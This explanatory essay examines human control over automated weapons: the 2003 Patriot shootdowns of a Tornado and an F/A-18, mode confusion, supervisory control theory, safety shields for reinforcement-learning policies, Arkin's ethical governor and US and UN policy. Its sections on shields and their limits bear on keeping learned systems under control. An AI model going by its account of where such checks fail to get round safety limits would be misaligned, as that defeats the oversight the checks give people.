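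The computer also classifies each object it tracks, largely by how it moves. A ballistic missile flies in an arc. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, descends toward the radar, but so does an aircraft landing nearby. The battery can also send a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one does not prove that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transmitter may be broken.

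A Patriot battery has two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the crew approves (control by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless the crew stops it (control by veto). According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews can set the mode separately for different threats and can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who began studying Patriot in the late 1970s, considers the mode a poor fit for Patriot, which works in lower, more crowded airspace where mistakes are more likely. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi missiles in 1991, and the Army trusted it after that war.

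### What "weapons free" means to a crew and to a computer

A higher commander sets the weapons control status for American air defenders. "Weapons hold" allows them to fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" allows them to fire at targets identified as hostile, and "weapons free" allows them to fire at anything not identified as friendly.

For a crew in semi-automatic mode, "weapons free" is a standing permission, so the crew may hold fire if an unknown track appears where an airliner is due. In automatic mode, the order sets a trigger, and the battery's computer fires at every track the status allows, including the airliner's, unless somebody intervenes. A commander who announces "weapons free" to batteries in both modes is therefore giving two different instructions with the same wording.

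This difference between permission and trigger mattered in 2003, although "weapons free" status probably did not cause either loss. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, writes that Patriots were on "weapons free", but uses the phrase to mean that a battalion could launch without higher approval. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in Iraq and had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both losses began when a battery reacted to a nonexistent missile.

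### The British Tornado, March 23

At 2:48 a.m. local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and the navigator. The aircraft was descending toward Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the British inquiry's findings.

The crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when the battery's computer displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. According to Scharre, the lieutenant in charge also radioed other Patriot units to ask whether they saw the missile. None did, but their radars may have been poorly placed to detect it. The crew then fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

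The crew therefore had permission to fire, and a person made the final decision. But the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very loose. They covered the many models available worldwide, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The crew had little information to compensate for this because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach the battalion only by radio through a neighboring battery, and it did not have the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

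The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the battery lacked the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Scharre concludes that the battery could not have read the Tornado's signal even if the aircraft had been sending one. The Ministry of Defence contradicts this, saying that the battery's equipment for the encrypted mode was working and that a reply in that mode would have prevented the shot.

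Scharre also writes that the crew had seconds to decide, while the inquiry puts the time at about one minute. The difference matters because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew was free to wait for that, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. Waiting also looked dangerous because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their radar.

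US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the shootdown on a failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and found that the Patriot crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but listed those rules among the causes.

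### The Navy F/A-18, April 2

After the Tornado's loss, the Army ordered crews to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. Units also began to keep their launchers in standby, which allowed a battery to track targets but not to fire. Against ballistic missiles, some batteries stayed in automatic mode. The result of an order to ready the launchers then depended on the mode:

| Engagement mode | Launchers in standby | Launchers ready |
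|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if the crew approves |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless someone stops it |

Shortly after midnight on April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer running the battalion's air battle, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." One battery's launchers came out of standby, and its computer immediately launched two missiles. They hit White's aircraft and killed him.

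Other sources support Scharre's account of this sequence. Hawley, who took part in the Army's later study of the shootdowns, describes the same automatic launch, as do Riggs's unnamed military sources, who said that the order "cocked the gun".

The claim that the tactical director did not mean to fire is less certain. Scharre does not discuss the director's intention. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Central Command's summary of its investigation is ambiguous. As quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it describes a command center that "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and violated procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) paraphrased this as an order to launch.

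Riggs's sources give Hawley's version some support, because they said the Patriots launched before anyone could check the supposed missile's speed. But none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody can replay what happened in that minute. It is well established that the launch was automatic, and the misunderstanding probably occurred.

Engineers use the term "mode confusion" for this kind of error, in which a person gives a machine a command that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The standby rule made the error easier to make. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before any shot, and the rule added a human step. But the step's name made it sound like a preparation, when in automatic mode it was the last human decision before the launch.

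The sources also disagree about what the radars detected. Central Command concluded that the batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley and Scharre, the missile track was a phantom caused by electromagnetic interference, probably between Patriot radars that stood unusually close together along the road to Baghdad. The interceptors flew to where the missile should have been, searched with their own seekers and found White's jet. In this account, White's IFF was working and the radar correctly showed his jet as an aircraft, so better aircraft identification would not have saved him.

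Scharre calls the interference unexpected and writes that the operators could not have known about it, but they did know about false tracks. Riggs had spent weeks with the same battalion before the invasion and repeatedly saw phantom missiles appear on its screens. Once, a contractor burst in shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers said afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did not warn the units in Kuwait. On April 2, however, the symbol looked more credible than the earlier phantoms, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery.

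An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. NBC News reported that White's father, citing Navy officials, said less than ten seconds passed between White seeing the launch and the missiles destroying his plane. In that time, someone would have had to realize that the battery had fired, doubt the track and abort both missiles. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

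### Four thousand friendly flights for each enemy missile

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links between air-defense systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating method was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That method would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

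With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate computer will be wrong about most of the missiles it reports. For example, if it recognized every enemy missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would report the nine real missiles and 41 false ones. A crew that fired at every missile symbol would be firing at friendly aircraft about four times out of five.

Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, so the risk to a pilot on any one sortie was fairly low. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, and Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) calculates that 18 percent of them shot down friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs this second figure.

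The crews had some reason to trust Patriot. According to Scharre, the battery that destroyed the Tornado had already intercepted Iraqi missiles and went on to hit three more. But testers had found before the war that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, and the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it. Armed Forces Journal describes the result as automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on the machine, and attributes it more to designers, trainers and commanders than to the crews, who did what the Army had taught them.

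A similar misidentification occurred on December 22, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, citing a Navy investigation, reports that the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Yemen's Houthi forces had fired at its group. A second jet narrowly escaped, and nobody died, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The case does not show that automatic firing was to blame.

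### When waiting means no intercept

Automatic mode exists because ballistic missiles arrive quickly. An Iraqi missile could fly at up to three times the speed of sound, or about 60 kilometers a minute, and the interceptor needs some of the remaining time to reach it. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo, because operators could not keep up if they had to approve each shot. He also warns against trusting the machine too little.

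The results in Iraq support using Patriot against missiles. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, with eight successes and one probable success, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Shooting down a missile also requires little of the discretion needed in other uses of force, because nobody is aboard and the other side can hardly treat the interception as a new attack. If the missile is correctly classified, almost the only reason to hold fire is to save interceptors, and a rule can cover that decision too. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that American forces left six other Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land.

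The argument that a mass attack would overwhelm human operators does not help to justify the Tornado's loss. The Patriot crew had a minute to assess a single target, and human approval was practical for that type of threat. The argument applies better to the April 2 shootdown, but nine missiles in a month is far from a mass attack.

Hawley writes that the details of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and fast for direct human control. A person can still approve the target once, which may take only a few seconds, and then leave those details to a computer. The battery that hit three more missiles after the Tornado did so while units were adopting the standby rule. If its launchers were in standby, requiring a human step did not prevent those intercepts.

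Approval takes longer when it must come from far away. After White's death, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense, and required its own specific approval for every shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often lands before approval can arrive. Iraq fired no more missiles at defended areas, so the rule was never tested. If it had, soldiers could have died waiting for permission to defend themselves, and their deaths would have mattered as much as White's.

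### A veto without independent information

A veto protects friendly aircraft only if the crew rejects false tracks more often than real ones. The earlier illustration had 41 false missiles and nine real ones. A crew that sees only identical missile symbols cannot tell them apart. If it vetoes one in ten at random, it prevents about four wrongful shots and lets through about one real missile. If it can also check something that exposes nine in ten false tracks and casts doubt on only one in 20 real missiles, it prevents about 37 wrongful shots and will probably still stop every real missile.

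Riggs describes a button that showed Patriot crews whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. This check would catch an aircraft mislabeled as a missile, but the speed came from the same radar as the label, so a phantom track might also have a missile's speed.

A second radar strengthens the evidence only if it does not share the first one's fault. According to the Central Command summary quoted by The Washington Post, the two batteries and the command center became "increasingly confident" on April 2 as their reports agreed. If the radars were interfering with one another, that agreement was very weak evidence. Stanislav Petrov, whom Scharre presents as the better example, had a satellite picture to check as well as the computer's alarm.

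In two other episodes, crews caught the computer's mistakes. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles farther south also had White's companion on its screen as a ballistic missile that night. Officers there had orders to launch, but they were far enough back to have time to study the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White saw 15 missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the command center. Its officers had authority to shoot, but after the previous night's mistake they no longer trusted the system, and they held fire on what were probably friendly aircraft. These accounts come from unnamed soldiers, but they are the best evidence that a Patriot crew's discretion could prevent a mistaken launch.

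Hawley doubts that armies can count on such alertness. People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and a general who asked for his help described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Patriot had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", similar to current US policy on autonomous weapons, but nobody had clearly defined the term. Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

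The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which keeps the launchers ready but makes the battery wait for explicit approval before firing. According to Armed Forces Journal, it replaced the standby rule and so removed the hazard of April 2. If nobody responds, the battery now holds fire instead of shooting. The setting would not have saved the Tornado, because a crew explicitly approved that shot. Preventing that mistake required crews who could question a track and had the information to do so. The Army now trains crews to question the computer's classification, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was still too short and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

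## Designs that give a machine room to refrain

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but on two other occasions crews reportedly doubted the computer's display and held fire. An autonomous weapon attacks without an operator, so it can hold fire on a target that meets its conditions only if its designers have designed it to allow that. Engineers distinguish between allowing a machine to do something and requiring it to, and they have worked out the mathematics of both, though mostly for factories and simulated mazes.

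### Whether every program is a trigger

Given the same sensor readings, stored data and random numbers, a computer program produces the same result every time. Suppose engineers give a missile battery permission to fire at any unidentified aircraft (condition T) and add a program that uses a test, C, to decide whether to use the permission. The battery then follows the rule "if T and C, then fire", which is a trigger with one more condition. On this argument, no machine can hold a permission. The people who wrote C exercised the discretion, perhaps years earlier and without seeing the aircraft.

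Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describe autonomous weapons as "triggered by the environment" because the user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that most lawyers and officials assume the weapon compares sensor data with a target profile that people have defined. A weapon that works this way cannot spare something that fits the profile.

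But being predictable does not by itself prevent a machine from holding a permission. A soldier might also act the same way if everything in and around the brain were the same, and we still say that soldiers can hold permissions. The difference that matters for limiting escalation is how much the authorizer has decided in advance. An authorizer who sets a trigger knows that a shot will follow once the conditions are met, whereas one who grants a permission knows only that no shot should come unless they are met, since the holder may still not fire.

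One way to tell a standing permission from an automatic trigger is to ask whether two pilots who obey the same rule could act differently once its conditions are met. If one could fire and the other hold fire without either breaking the rule, it is a permission. A trigger would require both to act the same way. The test also works for software. If a navy can replace a program that fires with one that holds fire in the same conditions, and both programs obey the same unchanged rule, then the rule is a permission.

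The skeptical argument still holds for the complete machine, because the rule and the software together are a trigger to anyone who knows both. Separating T from C gains very little if the same people wrote both at the same time with the same information. It gains more if C can use facts that nobody had when T was written, such as data on the aircraft from a second sensor.

Machine learning weakens the claim that discretion has simply moved to the designers. Engineers who train a program on millions of examples choose the data and the goal, but don't choose each response and often can't predict it. Some of the discretion therefore no longer belongs to any particular person. This will trouble anyone who, like Peter Asaro, wants a responsible person behind every use of lethal force.

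*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes to keep people responsible by improving the decision they make beforehand. The proposal is modeled on medical directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first work with a weapon in trials and simulations, slowing down its fast actions and speeding up its slow ones until a person could follow them. They would then sign an "advance control directive" that authorizes certain future actions within set bounds. Commanders would be better informed when they signed, but the directive does not provide a way to check whether it fits the situation when the weapon acts, as a doctor can at a patient's bedside. Someone would have to build that check into the weapon or keep a person available to make it.

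### Supervisors that forbid without commanding

The engineering version of a permission comes from supervisory control theory, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began in the 1980s. It deals with systems that change in sudden steps, such as a production line where machines start, finish and break down. The system being controlled is the "plant", each step is an "event", and the controller is the "supervisor". In *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989), the supervisor watches the events so far and then enables some of the next ones and disables others. An enabled event is "permitted to occur", but the supervisor cannot make it occur.

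Their simplest example is a machine with three states:

| State | What can happen next | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | It starts a job | Working |
| Working | It finishes the job | Idle |
| Working | It breaks down | Down |
| Down | Someone repairs it | Idle |

Suppose the supervisor can disable "start", for example when the shelf for finished parts is full. If it enables "start", the machine may begin in a second, in an hour or never. Let *f*(*w*) be the set of events the supervisor permits after history *w*, and let Σ(*q*) be the set of events physically possible in the current state *q*. The next event must belong to both sets, that is, to *f*(*w*) ∩ Σ(*q*). The supervisor can make *f*(*w*) smaller, but it never picks an event from the overlap.

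A supervisor, meaning the controller of a system, can prevent a machine from starting but can't prevent it from breaking down, so if a breakdown would be intolerable, the supervisor has to keep the machine off. Ramadge and Wonham call a desired pattern of behavior "controllable" if no unpreventable event can lead out of it. The same reasoning applies to a missile that nobody can recall. Launch is the last event anyone can forbid, so every doubt has to be taken into account before then.

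A second example shows how much freedom a supervisor can leave. A cat and a mouse live in a maze of five rooms with one-way doors, and the supervisor can close every door but one. It must keep the animals from meeting and ensure that both can always return to where they started. The solution lets either animal leave its room first. If the cat leaves first, the supervisor shuts the mouse in and the cat can roam the other rooms. If the mouse leaves first, the cat stays shut in and the mouse can visit any room from which it can return. The animals choose their own moves among the open doors. Ramadge and Wonham prove that in their basic theory there is always exactly one least restrictive solution, though in a hard case it may permit nothing.

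The theory treats the plant as producing events spontaneously and does not explain why one permitted event happens and another does not, so it leaves out the judgment a military reader would look for. A machine that starts whenever "start" is enabled fits the theory, and for that machine a permission works exactly like a trigger. The mathematics shows that allowing and commanding are different instructions, but whether the difference matters in practice depends on what receives them.

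Other engineers complained that real equipment mostly waits for commands. Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, therefore let the supervisor force certain events as well as disable them. A forced event preempts any other event that might have happened. A pedestrian who sees a slow car coming can force the event "cross the street" by hurrying, or disable it by giving up. Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, describe forced events as "mandatory commands", in contrast to "optional permissions", and give the example of an emergency shutdown, which has to override everything else going on.

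Tong and Cai also show that commands become harder to use well when sensors are poor, because a supervisor has to issue the same command in all situations that look the same to it. They construct a case in which the supervisor cannot distinguish three histories. After the second, something forbidden may happen unless the supervisor forces a particular event. But forcing that event rules out an acceptable event after the first history, and allowing a choice between two forced events rules out an acceptable one after the third. No supervisor of this kind can prevent the forbidden event and leave everything else possible. With poor sensors there is also, in general, no single least restrictive solution.

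The same difficulty arises when a supervisor relies on a radar that cannot distinguish a bomber from a lost airliner. A command to fire applies to both aircraft. A supervisor that can only forbid must forbid firing at either one to be sure of sparing the airliner. But if it permits firing at both, an executor that can distinguish them can still fire only at the bomber.

### Shields for learned policies

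Machine learning now uses an idea closely related to Ramadge and Wonham's. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and it may learn to do something dangerous. A shield is a separate module that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they take effect. The textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the approach to Alshiekh and colleagues, who published it in 2018.

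*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy π as picking one action in each state *s*, and a shield ∇ as assigning a set of allowed actions to each state. If π(*s*) is in ∇(*s*), the system takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the best action in ∇(*s*). The shield's definition does not depend on any particular policy, so a cautious policy and an aggressive one can run behind the same shield and behave differently while both stay within bounds, which is how the replacement test identifies a permission.

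A shield that allows only one action becomes a command. For a weapon, designers would therefore have to keep "hold fire" among the allowed actions in every state where they wanted room to refrain. Researchers already require shields to keep some acceptable action available. Those in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, must leave a way to continue within the rules whatever an adversary does, provided that the model includes that adversary.

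The experiments in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are modest. In one, a simulated agent had to cross a slippery grid to reach a goal without falling into lava. The shield kept the agent at a distance from the lava that depended on how much risk the experimenters allowed. In another grid, an adversary chased the agent, and the shield was built on the assumption that the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent. This let the agent learn its task without first having to learn from being caught.

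Classical shields guarantee that they will never let the system reach a bad state or interfere with a policy that was already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can keep both guarantees once some risk is acceptable. Suppose, for example, that a robotic patrol ship will meet one of two equally likely situations, and firing in either would certainly start a war. Suppose also that its government accepts a 50 percent risk of war, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple. A program that fires in only one of the situations, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but one that fires in both raises the risk to 100 percent.

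The shield, however, has information only about the situation that arises. If it allows firing in both, it fails to keep the risk below the limit. If it blocks firing in the first, it interferes with a program that would have fired only there and so stayed within the limit. A government that wants to cap its total risk of war therefore has to decide in advance which situation gets the permission, and give up some harmless freedom in the other.

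A popular type of shield checks each action separately and blocks it if it raises the risk by too much. Heck and colleagues also point out that two actions can each pass this check but together exceed the limit. A ship could start a war by moving a little closer, switching on its targeting radar and then firing a warning shot, even though each step looked acceptable. The remedy is a shield that also counts the risk the system has already taken.

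All these guarantees hold only within the designers' model. Designers can model lava on a grid exactly, but nobody has a comparable model of how a foreign government will respond to a sunk patrol boat. A shield can reliably enforce a limit such as "never fire beyond this line" but not "never start a war", because its designers do not know which situations lead to war.

### Arkin's ethical governor

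Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a filter of this sort for weapons in the 2000s with money from the US Army. His "ethical governor" sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that carries it out. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype in a simulator. It works through a series of checks:

1. The robot has authority to use lethal force, there is a military need, and a person has taken responsibility.
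2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition applies, whether from the law of war or from the rules of engagement.
4. At least one active obligation to use lethal force applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and firing position keeps the expected harm acceptable.

If any check fails, the robot does not fire. *Ronald C. Arkin*, a Just Security notice of Arkin's 2009 book, gives the same two basic conditions: the rules of engagement must require the attack, and the attack must not conflict with any law of war.

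Under the fourth check, Arkin's robot may fire only when it is obliged to, a condition written O(fire) in deontic logic. Soldiers may generally attack an enemy combatant whenever the law allows it, even without an order. The governor is therefore stricter than the law of war, and it would have spared the German enjoying the spring day at Anzio unless the rules had obliged the robot to attack him.

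If they had, the robot would have shot him. Once an obligation exists and the other checks succeed, the procedure ends in an attack, and the governor has no equivalent of the British soldiers' decision to scare him away. It drops the cases in which a soldier could choose, leaving only those in which a soldier has orders. It can still search for a less destructive weapon or a better firing position, but it cannot choose whether to attack.

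The design also depends heavily on who writes the obligations. The Sanremo menu of rules of engagement consists almost entirely of prohibitions and permissions. A governor given only those two kinds of rule would never fire, because nothing would oblige it to. Its commanders would have to add obligations, probably by turning mission orders into conditions such as "attack any tank in this valley". Each condition would be a floor, and floors are hard to get right for cases nobody has thought of.

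Two other features of the design do leave room to hold back. If the robot is unsure what it is looking at, it can maneuver for a better view instead of giving up or guessing. When the governor suppresses an attack, it reports the reason to the human operator and to the robot's planning software. Arkin and his colleagues acknowledged that they assumed robots would eventually be able to tell targets apart in the confusion of battle. Without that ability, a robot would apply the third and fourth checks to the wrong object.

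### A thousand alarms

An invented example shows the value of room to refrain. An air-defense system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real attacks and 950 are false. A trigger fires on every alarm. An executor with independent information, such as a camera where the system has only radar, refrains on 80 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the real ones. An executor that sees only the system's own data refrains on 10 percent of each.

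| Who or what responds | Wrongful shots | Real threats missed | Share of shots at real threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 950 | 0 | 5% |
| Executor with independent information | 190 | 5 | 19% |
| Executor with only the system's data | 855 | 5 | 5% |

Both executors miss five real threats, but the one with a camera avoids 760 wrongful shots and the one without avoids only 95. The executor without a camera holds fire at random and avoids 19 wrongful shots for every threat it misses. Holding fire at random is worse than ignoring every alarm if missing a threat is less than 19 times as bad as a wrongful shot, and worse than firing at every alarm if it is more than 19 times as bad.

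Discretion can do better when the executor has independent information. Let a missed threat be *R* times as bad as a wrongful shot, and count each wrongful shot as one unit of harm. Firing at every alarm causes 950 units, ignoring every alarm causes 50*R*, and letting the executor with the camera decide causes 190 + 5*R*. Discretion therefore causes less harm than any fixed policy of shooting or not shooting at alarms when *R* is between about 4 and 152.

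The calculation does not depend on the executor being human. A second machine would work equally well if its sensor and software did not fail in the same circumstances as the first.

If the engineers know beforehand what the camera has to look for, they should wire it into the trigger so that the system fires only when radar and camera agree. This would be a better trigger, with the same 190 wrongful shots and five missed threats. Discretion would then matter only for information whose importance nobody foresaw, such as the open bomb-bay doors on an aircraft that turns out to be dropping food.

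Discretion can also reduce harm when the executor knows nothing more about the target. A fixed threshold uses the same *R* every day. Suppose that delicate peace talks begin, and a wrongful shot now does so much damage that a missed threat is only twice as bad. The total harm is 950 if the system fires at everything, 200 if the executor with the camera decides, and 100 if every alarm is ignored. An executor who knows about the talks would stop firing altogether. Kennedy made a judgment of this kind when he put off the reprisal over Cuba.

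### Triggers that only stop, slow or refer

Designers who cannot build a machine with good judgment can still choose what happens automatically. In a one-way design, a trigger may stop a weapon, slow it down or refer the case to a superior, but no trigger may start or increase the use of force. Escalation requires both a standing permission and a separate decision at the time.

A drone under such a design might automatically hold fire if it lost its radio link, left its assigned area, ran past its time limit or got conflicting readings from two sensors. Even if all its readings were in order, it would wait for a person to decide whether to fire. The Patriot's later Weapon Safe setting also makes restraint automatic, since the battery holds fire if nobody responds. So does the emergency shutdown that Tong and Cai use to justify forced events.

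The main reason for treating the two directions differently is that a mistaken pause is usually easier to repair than a mistaken attack, which is also the reason for favoring consent over veto. Recognizing trouble also tends to be easier than working out the right response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes this point about recovery policies, which take over from the main program when it is heading somewhere dangerous. They are especially useful when the boundary of the dangerous region is easier to learn than the best course of action.

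The decision to escalate has to be separate in substance as well as on paper. If one program recommends an attack and another approves it from the same radar data, the approval resembles the third row of the alarm table. An officer with ten seconds and a "confirm" button may do no better. The person or program making the decision needs separate information, or at least enough time to request it.

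Stopping is also not always simple. Reniers and Cai mention landing an aircraft, which a controller can bring forward but cannot prevent, because the plane has to come down eventually. An armed drone that stops its mission in midair still has to fly home, circle or crash somewhere. Designers need to specify which, since a drone that flies home by the shortest route may cross a border it had been avoiding.

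Automatic fire against incoming missiles does not need this restriction, because it is unlikely to escalate a conflict. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input during an engagement. Sari notes that militaries have so far used such systems mainly against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. A one-way design can keep an automatic trigger for intercepting missiles if the weapon rarely mistakes something else for a missile.

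### An enemy who exploits the pause

An enemy can exploit the one-way design by learning what makes it pause. If a drone stops when it loses its link, the enemy will jam the link. If a missile battery holds fire when it detects an airliner's radio signal, a bomber may transmit that signal. The refusal rates in the alarm example came from honest mistakes, but an opponent who studies the system can raise those rates on purpose.

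Suppose attackers learn to look harmless, so that the executor with the camera refrains on 60 percent of real threats instead of 10 percent. It now misses 30 of the 50 attacks, while still avoiding 760 wrongful shots. It is therefore better than a trigger only if a missed threat is less than about 25 times as bad as a wrongful shot, whereas the earlier limit was 152 times. Discretion may still be worthwhile, but the case for it is much weaker, and a commander who relied on the earlier figures would not learn of the change until the attack.

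A time limit on the pause leaves open what the weapon does when time runs out. If it fires, it is under veto, and an enemy who jams the link can cause a shot that nobody approved. If it holds fire, the enemy can keep it from firing by continuing to jam the link. Referring the case upward helps if somebody can always be reached. A government could name a second and third person who may decide when the first is out of reach, but this gives more people the authority to fire, which Eisenhower accepted in the 1950s.

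Designers could instead try to make the pause less useful to an attacker. A ship that pauses before firing at a possible launch site can still defend itself against whatever the site launches. If a second battery covers the same airspace with a different kind of sensor, fooling one sensor achieves less. Yarynich's argument for Perimeter rested on similar reasoning. None of this works if a single missed attack would be fatal and no second defense exists, and a government in that position will be strongly tempted to let the machine fire.

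### What the American directive requires

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not ban either type, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force and makes senior officials responsible for reviewing autonomous weapons.

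One clause requires a system to complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. This is a one-way trigger because neither response increases the use of force.

The clause applies only when a weapon exceeds its limits and the machine can detect that it has. It would probably not have prevented either of the Patriot losses in 2003, because the missiles flew where and when expected, but the computers had misidentified the targets. An autonomous weapon under the directive can still act as a simple automatic trigger within its limits.

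On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Pentagon must then review it every year, its first fixed review cycle. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one of the memorandum's aims is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked the secretary of defense how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

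In late July, the Pentagon's update to its autonomous weapons policy was still pending, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The article recommends tightening the definitions because people routinely confuse the categories of weapon. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon has also been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its existing rules, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't count how often a weapon has paused for human approval.

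If a revision sped up testing but kept the clause about stopping, the clause would be less effective. The department uses testing to find out whether a weapon detects that it has exceeded its limits. A weapon that fails to detect this will not stop or request input, even if the directive requires it to.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On November 21, 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules and gave a group of experts two years to draft a text. They did not decide whether the text will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

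The experts' draft definition from June covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the human operating them. It does not distinguish a weapon that must fire at whatever fits its target profile from one that may hold fire, though this difference could affect what the law requires of each.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military one. The ICRC suggests that a person must complete this verification before launching the weapon. Sari replies that this is impossible when the weapon searches for its own targets, because the duty concerns the particular person or object under attack, and nobody knows at launch which that will be. An operator can check in advance that enemy tanks are lawful targets and that few civilians live in the area, but nobody can verify that a particular vehicle is one of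 those tanks until the weapon has found it.

If Sari is right, either the operator or the weapon has to be able to hold fire after activation, or the last part of the check can have no effect. The operator can do it if the weapon sends back a picture and waits. Otherwise the weapon has to do it, and the negotiators would have to decide how far to trust software with a partly legal judgment. The ICRC holds that nobody may ever delegate legal assessments to a machine.

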